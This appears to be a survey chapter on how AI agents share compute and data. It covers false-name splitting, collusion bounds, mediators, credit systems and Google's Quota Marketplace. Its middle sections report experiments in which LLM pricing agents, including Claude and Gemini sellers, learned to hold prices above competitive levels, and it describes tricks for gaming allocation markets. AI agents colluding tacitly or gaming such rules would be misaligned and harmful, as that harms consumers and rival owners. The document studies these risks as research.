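Suppose A's owner sends two identical agents, each with a budget of 1 and each valuing accelerator time at 8 and the data feed at 2, while B's owner still sends one. Accelerator time now costs 2 and the data feed costs 1. Both of A's agents spend everything on accelerator time, and B spends everything on the feed. The total utility for A's owner rises from 6.67 to 8, and B's utility falls from 5 to 4.

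This is the Nash optimum for three agents, and it passes the usual tests. B values its feed at 4 and either rival's half of the accelerator time at 3, so it envies neither. A proportional share for three agents is 3.33, and each agent has 4. But B values the whole bundle held by the rivals' owner at 6, and a proportional share for two owners is 5, both more than the 4 B has. These tests don't detect the problem because they compare agents, while the gains and losses go to owners.

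| Agents sent by the owners of A and B | Utility of A's owner | Utility of B's owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 6.67 | 5 |
| 2 and 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 and 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 19 and 1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 4.44 | 6.67 |
| 2 and 2 | 6.67 | 5 |

Splitting can hurt B more than lying about values can. An honest agent in this market gets at least the value of an equal share, however the others lie. But with n agents an equal share is 1/n, so every extra agent makes it smaller.

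B's owner can respond by also sending a second agent, which restores the original division but leaves both owners with more agents to run. If each extra agent costs its owner 0.5, the owners end up with 6.17 and 4.5, and both would have been better off sending one agent each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each owner gains by sending a second agent whether the other sends one or two.

The provider can fix this by giving each owner one budget to divide among its agents as it likes. If A gives each of its two agents half a unit of money, the prices return to 1.2 and 0.8 and the utilities to 6.67 and 5. The provider can still give some owners larger budgets, but it should do so openly rather than letting budgets depend on the number of agents.

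### Agents under false names

Giving each owner one budget works only if the provider knows which agents belong to the same owner. The standards described earlier don't provide this information. ERC-8004 gives each agent its own identity, so an owner can have as many identities as agents, and x402 lets an agent pay without opening an account.

In 2004, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara described bidding under false names as a new kind of fraud in internet auctions. Later work, cited in *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019), studied the use of false names in allocating a single divisible good. A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if no owner can gain by taking part under several identities.

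A truthful mechanism may still fail this test. Suppose A's values are in dollars and the provider uses VCG, in which each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the others. A's only rival is D, another owner's agent, which would pay $12 for both resources together and nothing for either alone. A would pay at most $10 for both, so it loses if it bids honestly. But A's owner could instead send two agents, one bidding $12 for the accelerator time and the other $12 for the feed. Both would win, and neither would pay anything, because the others' winning bids would total $12 with or without it. A's owner would get $10 of value for free, although no single agent could have gained by lying.

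Payments for data have a similar weakness. Suppose two owners hold datasets that are valuable only in combination. The Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing joint gains, gives each owner half. If one owner splits its dataset between two false names and all three pieces are necessary, each name gets a third, and the owner with two names collects two-thirds. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) uses this example to prove that no rule can both match the Shapley value exactly on the reported identities and be false-name-proof.

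Splitting into several agents does not always help an owner. In a voting game in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), a player that splits into two raises its share of the power from a half to two-thirds, but one that splits into five ends up with a sixth. In the equal-budget market, though, each extra agent gives its owner another budget at no charge, so the owner can profit from splitting without any skill.

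A provider that can't verify owners could charge a fee for each agent. The fee would have to be worth more than 1.67 units of utility to stop B's owner from adding a second agent, and owners with good reasons to run several agents would also have to pay it. Checking business registrations or payment details seems better where possible. Selling for real money removes the free budgets, since an owner who splits a dollar between two agents still has only a dollar. But it favours richer owners and, as the VCG example shows, may leave other ways to profit from false names.

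### When a group of agents lies

Agents with different owners can also coordinate their reports. In the larger market with five copies of A, five copies of B and five units of each resource, one copy of B gained nothing by reporting 7.5 and 2.5 instead of 6 and 4. The table shows what happens when more copies of B make the same false report.

| Copies of B that lie | Utility of each liar | Utility of each honest copy of B | Utility of each copy of A |
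|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 4.29 | 6.67 | 5.71 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 8 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 8 | 5.33 |
| 5 | 6 | – | 5.33 |

If all five lie, each gets 6 instead of 5. The lie works by lowering the price of the feed, but an honest copy of B gains more from the low price than the liars do. If one of the five is honest, it gets 8. If two are honest, the other three are worse off than if nobody had lied. The cartel is therefore unstable unless its members can bind one another or have the same owner.

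Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, worked out how much such groups can gain in the worst case. They define two measures for groups of up to c agents:

- The *group incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which every member can multiply its utility when the group lies together. It is set by the member that gains least.
- The *strong group incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which any one member can multiply its utility while no other member loses.

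For a single agent, both equal the ordinary incentive ratio, which is 2 for all three mechanisms in the next table. *Probabilistic serial* is a method for divisible goods in which every agent takes its favourite remaining good at the same speed and switches to its next favourite when that good runs out.

| Mechanism | Group incentive ratio | Strong group incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash welfare (divisible goods) | 2 | c + 1 |
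| Probabilistic serial | c + 1 | c + 1 |
| Round-robin (whole goods) | c + 1 | Unlimited for two or more agents |

The proof for the Nash rule uses the equal-budget market and scales utilities so that each member gets 1 when everyone is honest. At the honest prices, a unit of money buys at most one unit of utility. A member's gain is therefore at most the cost of its new bundle at those prices minus its budget of 1.

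The goods fall into two groups: those that the lie makes cheaper and the rest. Honest agents spend at least as much as before on the cheaper goods, so the group as a whole can't get more of these, measured at the honest prices. The other goods cost at least as much as before, and the group has only c units of money to spend on them, so its members' gains total at most c. If they share the gains equally, each at most doubles its utility. If one member takes everything, it reaches c + 1.

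Groups can come very close to these limits. Suppose 100 agents divide 100 goods. Five colluders value all the goods equally, while the other 95 agents have no use for five of them. If everyone is honest, each agent can get one good's worth. If the colluders pretend not to want those five goods either, they can get them anyway, because nobody else claims them, and they also get an equal share of the other 95. Each then has 1.95, or one of them has 5.95 and the others still have 1. (Withholding goods that nobody claims would not help, since colluders could report a tiny interest in them.)

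These results favour the Nash rule when the colluders have different owners. Each owner will want a share of the gains, and the Nash rule limits how much they can all gain at once. The bound of c + 1 is more relevant when one owner controls the group and cares mostly about one of its agents. That bound doesn't apply if the owner will let some of its agents lose, because it covers only lies that leave no member worse off.

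### High prices without an agreement

Agents may learn to collude without their owners planning it. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs that repeatedly competed on price came to charge more than the competitive price. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to punish a rival that cut its price and then return to the high price.

Language models do the same without any training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told sellers run by GPT-4 only to maximise long-run profit, and prices soon rose above the competitive level. The sellers' written plans mentioned fear of price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that when the researchers inserted such reasoning and reran the market from that point, prices rose significantly. This suggests that the reasoning partly caused the high prices.

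Those sellers were all alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. A *patient* seller was told to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
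| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) suggests that adding a few more sellers, or some variety among them, may not solve the problem. Lee ran markets with four sellers for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four companies with as little reasoning as possible. The next table shows profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopoly would earn.

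| Models running the four sellers | Profit on this scale | Runs in which prices settled (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| GPT | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

The four Claude sellers charged about 44% more than the competitive price, compared with 11% for Keppo and colleagues' four sellers. The two markets differ in detail, but the number of sellers is not a reliable safeguard against collusion. Mixing models does not reliably help either, since mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average than markets with one model. The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and customers left, rather than because they competed.

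In the mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and usually kept prices up, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. Its rivals charged a few cents less, and after the first 30 rounds Gemini cut its price in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts. The honest copy of B profited from the others' restraint in the same way. An authority that punished whichever seller raised prices first would miss the sellers that gained most.

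How an owner sets up an agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where the lowest price takes the whole market, so competition should be strongest. Agents that saw the full price history and named one price each round kept prices high, but agents that saw only a summary, and set the probability of charging each price every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. A provider that wants competition could therefore restrict what agents see, and it should test agents as their owners will run them.

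In all these experiments, sellers set their own prices. In an equal-budget market, the provider's rules set the prices, so the corresponding danger is that buyers learn to understate what they want. Aldridge describes something similar in a simulated financial market, where learning programs kept their profits high by responding too weakly to what they knew.

### Agents that share a model

Aldridge's survey distinguishes two ways in which learning programs reach such results: through the threat of punishment and through a shared bias in how they learn. The shared bias can keep profits high even when punishment would not work, and it matters more as owners come to rely on the same few models.

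Markets usually work well even when individual traders make poor decisions. In a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, programs that bid at random, subject only to a rule against making a loss, captured nearly all the gains from trade. Aldridge argues that this works because each trader's errors are independent of the others', whereas agents running on one model may all err in the same direction.

This effect was strong among Lee's sellers. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and earned less than half the competitive profit. They described this coordination as a stable, cooperative outcome, even though it was bad for all of them.

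Agents that share a model can still behave differently. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran five competing firms that chose quantities instead of prices. The firms kept prices above the Nash equilibrium level, but some held back much more output than others, and the firms' gains were unequal.

*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the model's provider as the real player. In their theory, each provider advises many clients and wants to maximise the clients' total utility. When clients play a game only once, shared advice changes the equilibria only if some provider advises more than one participant in the same game. A provider that advised all five copies of B would meet this condition. It could raise their total from 25 to 30 by telling them all to lie, and every copy would follow the advice.

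A provider with more clients can do worse than a smaller rival. In one prisoner's dilemma, a provider with 90% of the clients tells them to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, while its small rival tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients lose 2.3 on average, and the small provider's lose 0.4. If the game repeats indefinitely and the providers are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, even though nobody sees which model advised an opponent.

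The theory assumes that clients always follow the advice and that providers care about their clients as a group. But Shaki and colleagues accept that today's models arguably aim to help each user separately. So the theory describes what a dominant provider could do, and it gives no evidence that any provider does this now.

### Choosing an agent as a game between owners

Owners choose a model, its instructions and its tools before any bargaining starts, and the best choice depends on what the other owner has chosen. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat this choice as a separate game. In their example, two owners need agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a costly model or a cheap one, and owner 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell of the table lists owner 1's utility, then owner 2's.

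| Owner 2's choice | Owner 1 uses the costly model | Owner 1 uses the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Costly model | 3.91 and 4.23 | 4.84 and 2.24 |
| Cheap model | 3.41 and 4.81 | 4.62 and 3.85 |
| Costly model and tool | 2.82 and 4.64 | 4.05 and 2.36 |
| Cheap model and tool | 2.51 and 5.04 | 3.90 and 3.90 |

The cheap model is always better for owner 1, and the cheap model with the tool is always better for owner 2, so each gets 3.90. Each would get more if both used costly models and no tool.

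Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a *mediator*, such as the platform that hosts the agents, should influence these choices. It could ban some options, pay owners to choose others, recommend a combination, or control what owners know. If it bans the tool, both owners choose the cheap model, with utilities of 4.62 and 3.85. The product of these utilities is the largest in the table, but owner 2 ends up slightly worse off than without the ban. The ban is therefore Nash-optimal if the disagreement point is zero, but owner 2 would refuse it if the disagreement point is the unmediated result.

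A mediator can influence owners by promising payments it never has to make. Suppose two owners must use the same message format, but one prefers format A and the other prefers format B. The mediator can promise each owner a large bonus for using A when the other uses B. Each owner then does best by using A whatever the other does, so both use A and the mediator pays nothing. Alternatively, the mediator can toss a coin to decide which format to recommend to both, which is efficient and gives each owner an equal chance of getting the format it prefers.

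A 2026 version, Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, adds a calculation based on real bargaining between 13 language models. Restricting both owners to Google's Gemini models, excluding one older version, raised their total utility in equilibrium by 11%. Including that version created a second equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. Recommending pairs of models and rewarding owners who followed the advice raised the total by 30%, with rewards equal to about 10% of the original total.

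These figures come from solving the game, not from observing owners' choices. The solution assumes that owners are rational, that both they and the mediator know how every pair of models performs, and that the mediator wants the highest total. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could maximise the Nash product instead. They accept that intervention can do harm, and suggest requiring that it leave no owner worse off.

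Owners may also manipulate a mediator that adapts its rules to the available models. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) describes a "Poisoned Apple", a new model whose release leads the regulator to choose different market rules, even though nobody uses the model in the resulting equilibrium. The side that releases it can gain while the other side loses, and giving the regulator power to restrict models can make this worse.

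### Delegating the decision itself

The Technion mediator influences which agents owners send but does not act for them. An older kind of mediator acts for those who choose to delegate to it, and it announces in advance what it will do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this older kind with six language models in four games where everyone gains from cooperation but each player has an incentive to defect. The models proposed mediators, voted for one and then decided whether to delegate. They achieved about 70% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% without a mediator. Three of the models averaged over 85%, but the older GPT-4o reached only 24%.

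The race to send more agents shows how such a mediator works. Suppose each owner can run at most two agents, and a second one still costs 0.5. If both owners delegate, the mediator sends one agent for each, and A's owner gets 6.67 while B's gets 5. If only one delegates, the mediator sends two agents for that owner. A's owner would get at most 6.17 by refusing while the other delegates, and B's at most 4.5, so neither would gain by refusing.

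The mediator's response when only one side delegates is therefore crucial. In the simulated marketplace of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), the instructions given to agents include a warning that cancelling the trade in this case prevents exploitation but may discourage agents from using the mediator at all.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can support any outcome that everybody prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. But the bad equilibrium also remains, because if each owner expects the other to refuse the mediator, both may as well refuse and send two agents. The mediator also can't stop an owner from delegating to it and then sending a second agent under a false name, so mediation also depends on reliable identity.

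## Repeated allocation of computing power with artificial credits

When agents meet repeatedly, one can take less today in return for more tomorrow. Suppose A and B share one unit of accelerator time today and another tomorrow, with no data feed. A's job is urgent, so A values today's unit at 8 and tomorrow's at 2, while B values them at 6 and 4. These values match the original example, so with equal budgets today's unit again costs 1.2 and tomorrow's 0.8. B gives up most of today's unit in return for all of tomorrow's.

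When computing power is allocated repeatedly, giving agents equal budgets of artificial credits can improve on an equal split even if they all want the same single resource, because an hour on a chip today is in effect a different good from an hour on it tomorrow.

Agents need a way to save in order to trade across time. They can save *artificial credits*, which are tokens they can spend only inside one allocation system. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), users gain credits when they yield a resource and lose credits when they take it. A user can therefore yield when a delay matters little and use the credits when time is critical.

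The difficulty is that A and B may not know today what they will need tomorrow, and the provider knows even less.

### From fixed quotas to Karma

The oldest rule is a fixed quota, which gives each agent the same share every day whether or not the agent needs it. Agents can't manipulate a quota, but chips sit idle whenever an agent has no work for them. Max-min sharing gives the unused part to agents that want more. If three agents are each entitled to a third of a cluster and one wants only a tenth, the other two can get up to 45% each.

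*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min sharing to jobs that need several resources at once. An agent's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest fraction of, and the rule makes these fractions as equal as it can. Suppose two agents share a cluster with 12 processors and 12 gigabytes of memory. Each of agent A's jobs needs one processor and almost no memory, while each of agent B's needs one processor and 2 gigabytes. If each agent got half of both resources, A could run six jobs and B three. Under dominant resource fairness, A can run eight and B four, with A using two-thirds of the processors and B two-thirds of the memory.

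This rule is truthful, and no agent does worse than under an equal split. But it is not designed to reach the Nash optimum, which here is six jobs each, because 6 × 6 is more than 8 × 4.

Under max-min sharing, an agent that gives up its share in one round gets no credit for it in later rounds. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, give an example with three agents who each contribute one unit of computing power a round. The first two want two units in each of three rounds. The third wants nothing in the first two rounds and six units in the last. Each agent wants six units in total, but max-min sharing gives the first two agents four each and the third only one.

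As a remedy, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) proposed Karma, a system that guarantees each agent a fixed fraction of its own share and gives the rest to whoever has received least so far. Agents earn credits when others borrow their unused share and spend credits when they borrow from others.

| Rule | Last round (agents 1, 2, 3) | Total (agents 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min sharing in each round | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 1 |
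| Karma, with half of each share guaranteed | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 |
| LendRecoup | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

LendRecoup is Zahedi and Freeman's own rule. An agent gains one credit for each unit it lends, loses one for each unit it borrows, and has its credits added to its share in the next round. In the example, the third agent enters the last round with two credits and can claim three units, while the other two owe their entire normal shares.

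Zahedi and Freeman compared these rules on 2011 records of processor requests from a Google cluster, with 50 simulated agents and 500 rounds. Karma left 36.5% of the agents worse off than if they had not shared their machines, though the worst-off agent typically lost only about 4%. LendRecoup left no agent worse off. Nash welfare was almost the same under all the rules, so it gives little reason to prefer one over another.

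But repaying lenders gives agents a reason to lie. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats all agents alike can be truthful, be Pareto efficient and give lenders this kind of priority. In their proof, an agent hides its need for one unit in the first round. It loses that unit but earns credit that brings it an extra half unit in the second round and an extra unit in the fifth, so its total rises from 4 to 4.5.

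### When some hours matter more than others

All these rules count hours or chips and treat every hour an agent requests as equally valuable. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails even when jobs have only two possible values, high and low.

Suppose two agents share two chips today and two tomorrow. One agent's jobs are worth 10 per chip today and 1 per chip tomorrow, and the other's are worth 1 today and 10 tomorrow. Each agent wants both chips on both days. A rule based only on these requests treats the agents the same and gives each one chip a day, for a total value of 11 each. If each agent instead got both chips on the day it values them more, each would get 20.

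The agents could hide their less important jobs to save credits, but this can waste chips. Suppose two chips are available each day. Each chip is worth 1 to the first agent today and 10 tomorrow, while the second agent has no work today and values each chip at 10 tomorrow. Under a rule like Karma, if the first agent uses today's chips, the second gets both of tomorrow's. The first agent therefore asks for nothing today, and each agent gets one chip tomorrow, worth 10. Today's chips stand idle although the first agent could use them. With equal budgets and prices, the first agent would use today's chips and buy slightly less than half of tomorrow's, and both agents would get a total value of 11.

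Sivan and colleagues also prove that counting hours can be very unfair when all jobs are equally valuable. Suppose *n* agents share *n* chips for *n* days, and one agent needs chips only on the first day. An hour-counting rule doesn't account for this, so it gives that agent one chip for that day, while an equal share over the whole period would be *n* chip-days. In a market, the agent can spend all its credits on the first day.

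This comparison is rather generous to markets because the agents in the market know that one of them will have no work later, while the hour-counting rule does not use that information. But it is realistic to assume that an agent knows more about its own future work than the provider does, and prices let it act on that knowledge.

### How Google's Quota Marketplace works

Google's internal market for AI training chips, the Quota Marketplace, is the largest test of these ideas so far. Google used to divide most of these chips among business units and teams every three or six months, after long negotiations. The market, which Sivan and colleagues described in July 2026, now reallocates chips about once a minute for part of the company's machines.

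Company-level administrators give each business unit a *market weight*, which is its total purchasing power. Administrators in each unit then give its teams a regular income of credits. If a unit with weight W issues C credits an hour, each credit is worth W/C in a common currency, so a unit that issues twice as many credits halves the value of each one and gets no additional chips. Units pay the company real money for their weights, so credits cost money even though nobody can spend them elsewhere.

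Teams submit jobs as before and rank them by priority. A bidding program from Google goes down each team's list, estimates what the jobs will cost, and bids for each type of chip. Users can set a maximum price for a job, and each team's bid limit depends on its income. Most users keep the default settings.

The system then finds a price p for each type of chip. A team that bids b credits and wants d chips gets b/p chips or d chips, whichever is less. Suppose three teams bid 50, 30 and 20 credits for 100 chips. If they all want more chips than their bids can buy, the price is 1 and they get 50, 30 and 20 chips, just as they would in a trading post. If the first team wants only 20 chips, the price falls to 0.625, and the others get 48 and 32.

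Some units also own chips, which lowers the price their teams pay. A unit that owns 100 chips and rents 50 more at 3 credits each charges its teams 1 credit for each of the 150 chips, which exactly covers the rent.

### What the market has achieved

The Quota Marketplace manages several hundred thousand chips and has several thousand daily users. Sivan and colleagues, who all work for Google, compared one popular type of chip in the market with the same type in a conventional pool of similar size.

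| Average share of chips | Quota Marketplace | Conventional pool |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 93% | 75% |
| Running prioritised jobs | 87.3% | 41.5% |
| Running other jobs that filled spare capacity | 5.7% | 33.5% |

The difference is large, but this was not a controlled experiment, and the two pools may have had different kinds of work. The figures also measure how busy the chips were, not how valuable the work was. Part of the rise in prioritised jobs may have happened only because a team's bid now determines a job's priority.

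The market can take chips back within minutes, so it can use capacity that would otherwise be held in reserve. Google keeps spare chips in case its public services suddenly need them, and new chips often arrive before the units that ordered them can use them. Over ten weeks, lending out these two reserves added at least 25% to the market's capacity.

Prices also changed what people used. A new type of chip was very cheap at first because teams had to adapt their software to it. They did so without instruction from managers, and the chip's price soon rose almost to that of a comparable older chip.

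In the market, running jobs are interrupted more often than under fixed quotas. In about 10% of cases, a team had bought enough chips, but there were too few in the location where its job had to run. In about another 1%, enough chips were free but not connected in the shape the job needed.

### Fairness in chips and the Nash optimum

Sivan and colleagues prove two theorems about a simplified version of the market, with one type of chip and no chips owned by business units. Each team gets all its credits at the start. The proofs assume that no team is large enough to affect prices, that teams always want at least as many chips as there are, and that they can estimate future needs and prices and spend their credits optimally.

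The first theorem is that the result is Pareto efficient, even when jobs differ in value. The proof is the same as for a one-time market.

The second theorem concerns weighted max-min fairness, which here means each team gets chips in proportion to its weight. Teams that need chips when prices are high get fewer for their credits. If no team pays, on average, more than f times the overall average price, every team gets at least 1/f of its proportional share. For example, if no team pays more than 25% above average, every team gets at least 80% of its share. Sivan and colleagues observed that long-run average prices do not differ much between teams, but give no figures.

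This standard measures how many chips each agent gets rather than how much it benefits from them, so it differs from both the Nash optimum and max-min fairness in utility. When A and B share accelerator time today and tomorrow, a proportional share is one unit each. At the Nash optimum, A pays 1.2 for each unit and gets 0.83 units, while B gets 1.17. A has fewer chips than B but a higher utility, 6.67 compared with 5.

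The theory suggests that Google's market could come close to the Nash optimum, although Google did not design it to do so. If teams could plan perfectly and always wanted more chips than they could buy, the simplified market would be a Fisher market in which each day's chips are a separate good. Its equilibrium would maximise weighted Nash welfare, with the market weights as exponents. Real teams can't predict prices that well, and many can use only a limited number of chips, so the market's result can differ from the Nash optimum.

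### If the owners were rivals

Teams at Google compete for chips, but they have one employer, which decides how much weight each team's work gets. Sivan and colleagues note that everyone agrees on the aim of maximising value to the company, and managers can settle disagreements. Rival owners of AI agents have no such authority above them. A provider could give all owners equal weight or sell the weights, but selling them would give richer owners more chips.

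Administrators can also create extra credits for a team with an urgent project. Sivan and colleagues describe this as an advantage, because nobody has to decide which team will lose chips. But if the supply of chips is fixed, the extra credits still reduce what everyone else can buy. Teams that work together may accept this, but rivals would probably demand a fixed rule for issuing credits.

A team can bid only as much as it could keep paying for two hours, which prevents teams from hoarding credits and then flooding the market with them. Google's policy also forbids teams from deliberately disrupting others, which matters because Sivan and colleagues describe two tricks that the system doesn't fully prevent.

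The first uses exchange rates. Suppose a business unit with a weight of 100 issues 100 credits an hour, so each is worth 1. One of its teams saves 500 credits. If the unit then issues only 10 credits an hour, each is worth 10, and the team's savings are worth 5,000. The system could reduce old savings to compensate, but teams would be angry to see their credits disappear.

The second trick is to bid for a huge job that is very unlikely to start and is set to fail if it does. The bid raises prices for everyone else but costs the team nothing, because teams pay only for chips they use. The system could instead charge for the chips it allots, but then teams would sometimes pay for chips they never used. VCG payments are another option, but they would charge different prices for similar jobs, which users would find harder to understand.

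Rival owners would have good reasons to try both tricks, and a large owner could also profit by holding back its bids to lower prices. An outside provider would have to check who owns each agent, whereas Google already knows which teams exist. Google's results are good evidence that frequent pricing keeps scarce chips busy, but much weaker evidence that rivals would share them fairly.

### What one agent can secure against all the others

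An owner whose agent competes with rivals may care less about the equilibrium than about what the agent can get no matter how the others behave. Theorists study this with a simple model in which *n* agents share one machine for many rounds. In each round, every agent has a private value for using the machine, independent across agents and rounds.

With *n* agents, the usual benchmark for each is what it would get if it had the machine in its favourite 1/*n* of the rounds. The agents can't always all reach this benchmark, because several may need the machine in the same round. Suppose there are ten agents, each of which needs the machine in a random tenth of the rounds. In about 35% of rounds nobody needs it, so even a planner who knew all the agents' needs in advance could give each agent only about 65% of its benchmark. As the number of agents grows, this maximum falls towards 1 − 1/e, or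 about 63%.

In 2021, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer showed that an agent can secure half its benchmark in a repeated first-price auction with credits, even if all the others work together against it. There are as many credits as rounds, each agent starts with an equal share, and the winner of each round pays its bid. The agent bids 2 credits in the rounds it values most and nothing in the rest. The others together have about one credit per round, so they can outbid it in at most half the rounds. In the other half, it wins whenever it wants the machine, and it has just enough credits to do so. A lower bid would let the others block it more often, and a higher bid would use up its credits sooner.

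A fixed bid can't guarantee more than half of the benchmark, because opponents know what they have to beat. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent does better with a random bid between 0 and about 2.41 credits, with every amount equally likely. If the others bid 1 credit in every round, the agent's bid is higher 59% of the time. If they bid 2 credits in every second round, it also wins 59% of its favourite rounds. This strategy guarantees 2 − √2 (about 59%) of the benchmark, and no strategy that draws its bids from the same distribution throughout can guarantee more than 60%.

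*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, a paper by Lin, Fikioris and colleagues for the theory conference ITCS 2026, raised the guarantee to 62.5% with simpler rules. Each agent either asks for the machine or doesn't, and the winner is drawn at random from those that ask. If *k* agents ask, the winner pays 8/3 × *k*/(*k* + 1) credits, which is 1.33 if it asks alone and 1.78 if it has one rival.

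The agent's strategy is to ask in its favourite rounds. The others have to ask often to block it, and they pay more credits when they compete with one another or with the agent. The agent gets at least 1 − 3/8 = 5/8 (62.5%) of its benchmark if it never runs out of credits, and if it does run out, it has already won at least the same share. The price contains the factor 8/3 because that makes the two guarantees equal. A numerical search found no other price schedule that gives this strategy a better guarantee.

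This strategy is not an equilibrium, because agents that all follow it have credits left over. It becomes an equilibrium if prices are about 2% higher and agents must ask for the machine a minimum number of times. Each agent then gets at least 63% of its benchmark in equilibrium, but can secure only 61% against hostile opponents.

| Rule and strategy | Share of benchmark secured |
|---|---|
| First-price auction, fixed bid | 50% |
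| First-price auction, random bid | 59% |
| Price that depends on competition, asking in favourite rounds | 62.5% |
| First-price auction, bids that depend on remaining credits | 63% |
| Ceiling for any rule with many agents | 63% |

The last improvement came from *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, September 2026). It uses the ordinary auction, but the agent adjusts its bids to its share of the remaining credits and the number of rounds left. This lets the agent secure its *fair floor*, a benchmark from *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025). With equal budgets, the fair floor is the utility the agent would get if it shared the machine with *n* − 1 copies of itself and the machine always went to whoever needed it most.

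For example, if there are two agents and one has values spread evenly between 0 and 1, its fair floor is an average value of 0.333 per round. It would get 0.25 by taking turns and 0.375 by receiving its favourite half of the rounds, which is the benchmark. The fair floor is 89% of the benchmark here, and it is never below the 63% ceiling.

Csóka also shows that in any equilibrium of a long auction, no other allocation could multiply every agent's utility by more than 1.283. This measure doesn't depend on the units in which each agent's utility is expressed. But it doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is within a factor of 1.283 of the Nash optimum, because switching to that optimum might help some agents a great deal and others not at all.

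These guarantees are useful for an owner with a weak agent. Most of the strategies are short rules that any program can follow, and they work even if every other agent is more capable. But the agent has to know how its needs vary, and the guarantees hold only over many rounds. They also assume that opponents can't predict when an agent will need the machine, which is false if everyone has a deadline in the same week. An opponent that can add agents under false names could also reduce everyone else's share of the credits.

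### Jobs that can wait

The model also assumes that a job loses all its value if it doesn't run immediately. This fits telescope observations of a passing event, but many AI training jobs can wait. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to jobs that stay in a queue and expire at random.

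When jobs can wait, an agent can secure a larger share of its benchmark, because the machine can run old jobs in rounds when no important new ones arrive. Over a long period, this share rises towards 100% as the chance that a job expires in any round falls towards zero.

Each agent reports how many of the jobs in its queue rank in its top 1/*n*, and the scheduler holds a draw among the agents that report at least one. To discourage exaggeration, it tracks, for every pair of agents, how much each agent's reports have reduced the other's chances. An agent that has done too much harm must report zero for a while. Honest reports do no harm on average, so an honest agent rarely has to do this.

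Serving one job now delays others later, so the scheduler measures this harm by simulating two futures, one with the agent's actual report and one with a typical honest report. Both simulations use the same random events and stop as soon as their queues match, which keeps the computation manageable however long the system runs.

Jobs that occupy a machine for several rounds are harder to accommodate. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) proves a guarantee of almost half the benchmark for such jobs.

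### Nash welfare when the future is unknown

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* argues that repeated allocation should aim for long-run Nash welfare, the product of what each party gets over the whole period. Maximising the product separately each day is not enough, as A and B show.

| What the provider does | Utilities of A and B | Product |
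|---|---|---|
| Maximises each day's product separately | 5 and 5 | 25 |
| Counts what each agent already has | 4 and 7 | 28 |
| Knows both days' values in advance | 6.67 and 5 | 33.3 |

In the second row, the provider divides today's time equally because neither agent has anything yet. B then has less than A and values tomorrow's time more, so B gets all of it. The provider would have given A more today if it had known that A would have little use for tomorrow's time.

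In the worst case, an equal split among *N* agents reaches only 1/*N* of the best possible Nash welfare. Banerjee and others proved that no rule that must divide each good as it arrives can guarantee substantially more. But Huang and colleagues point out that the proof uses values that differ by exponentially large factors, which should be rare in practice.

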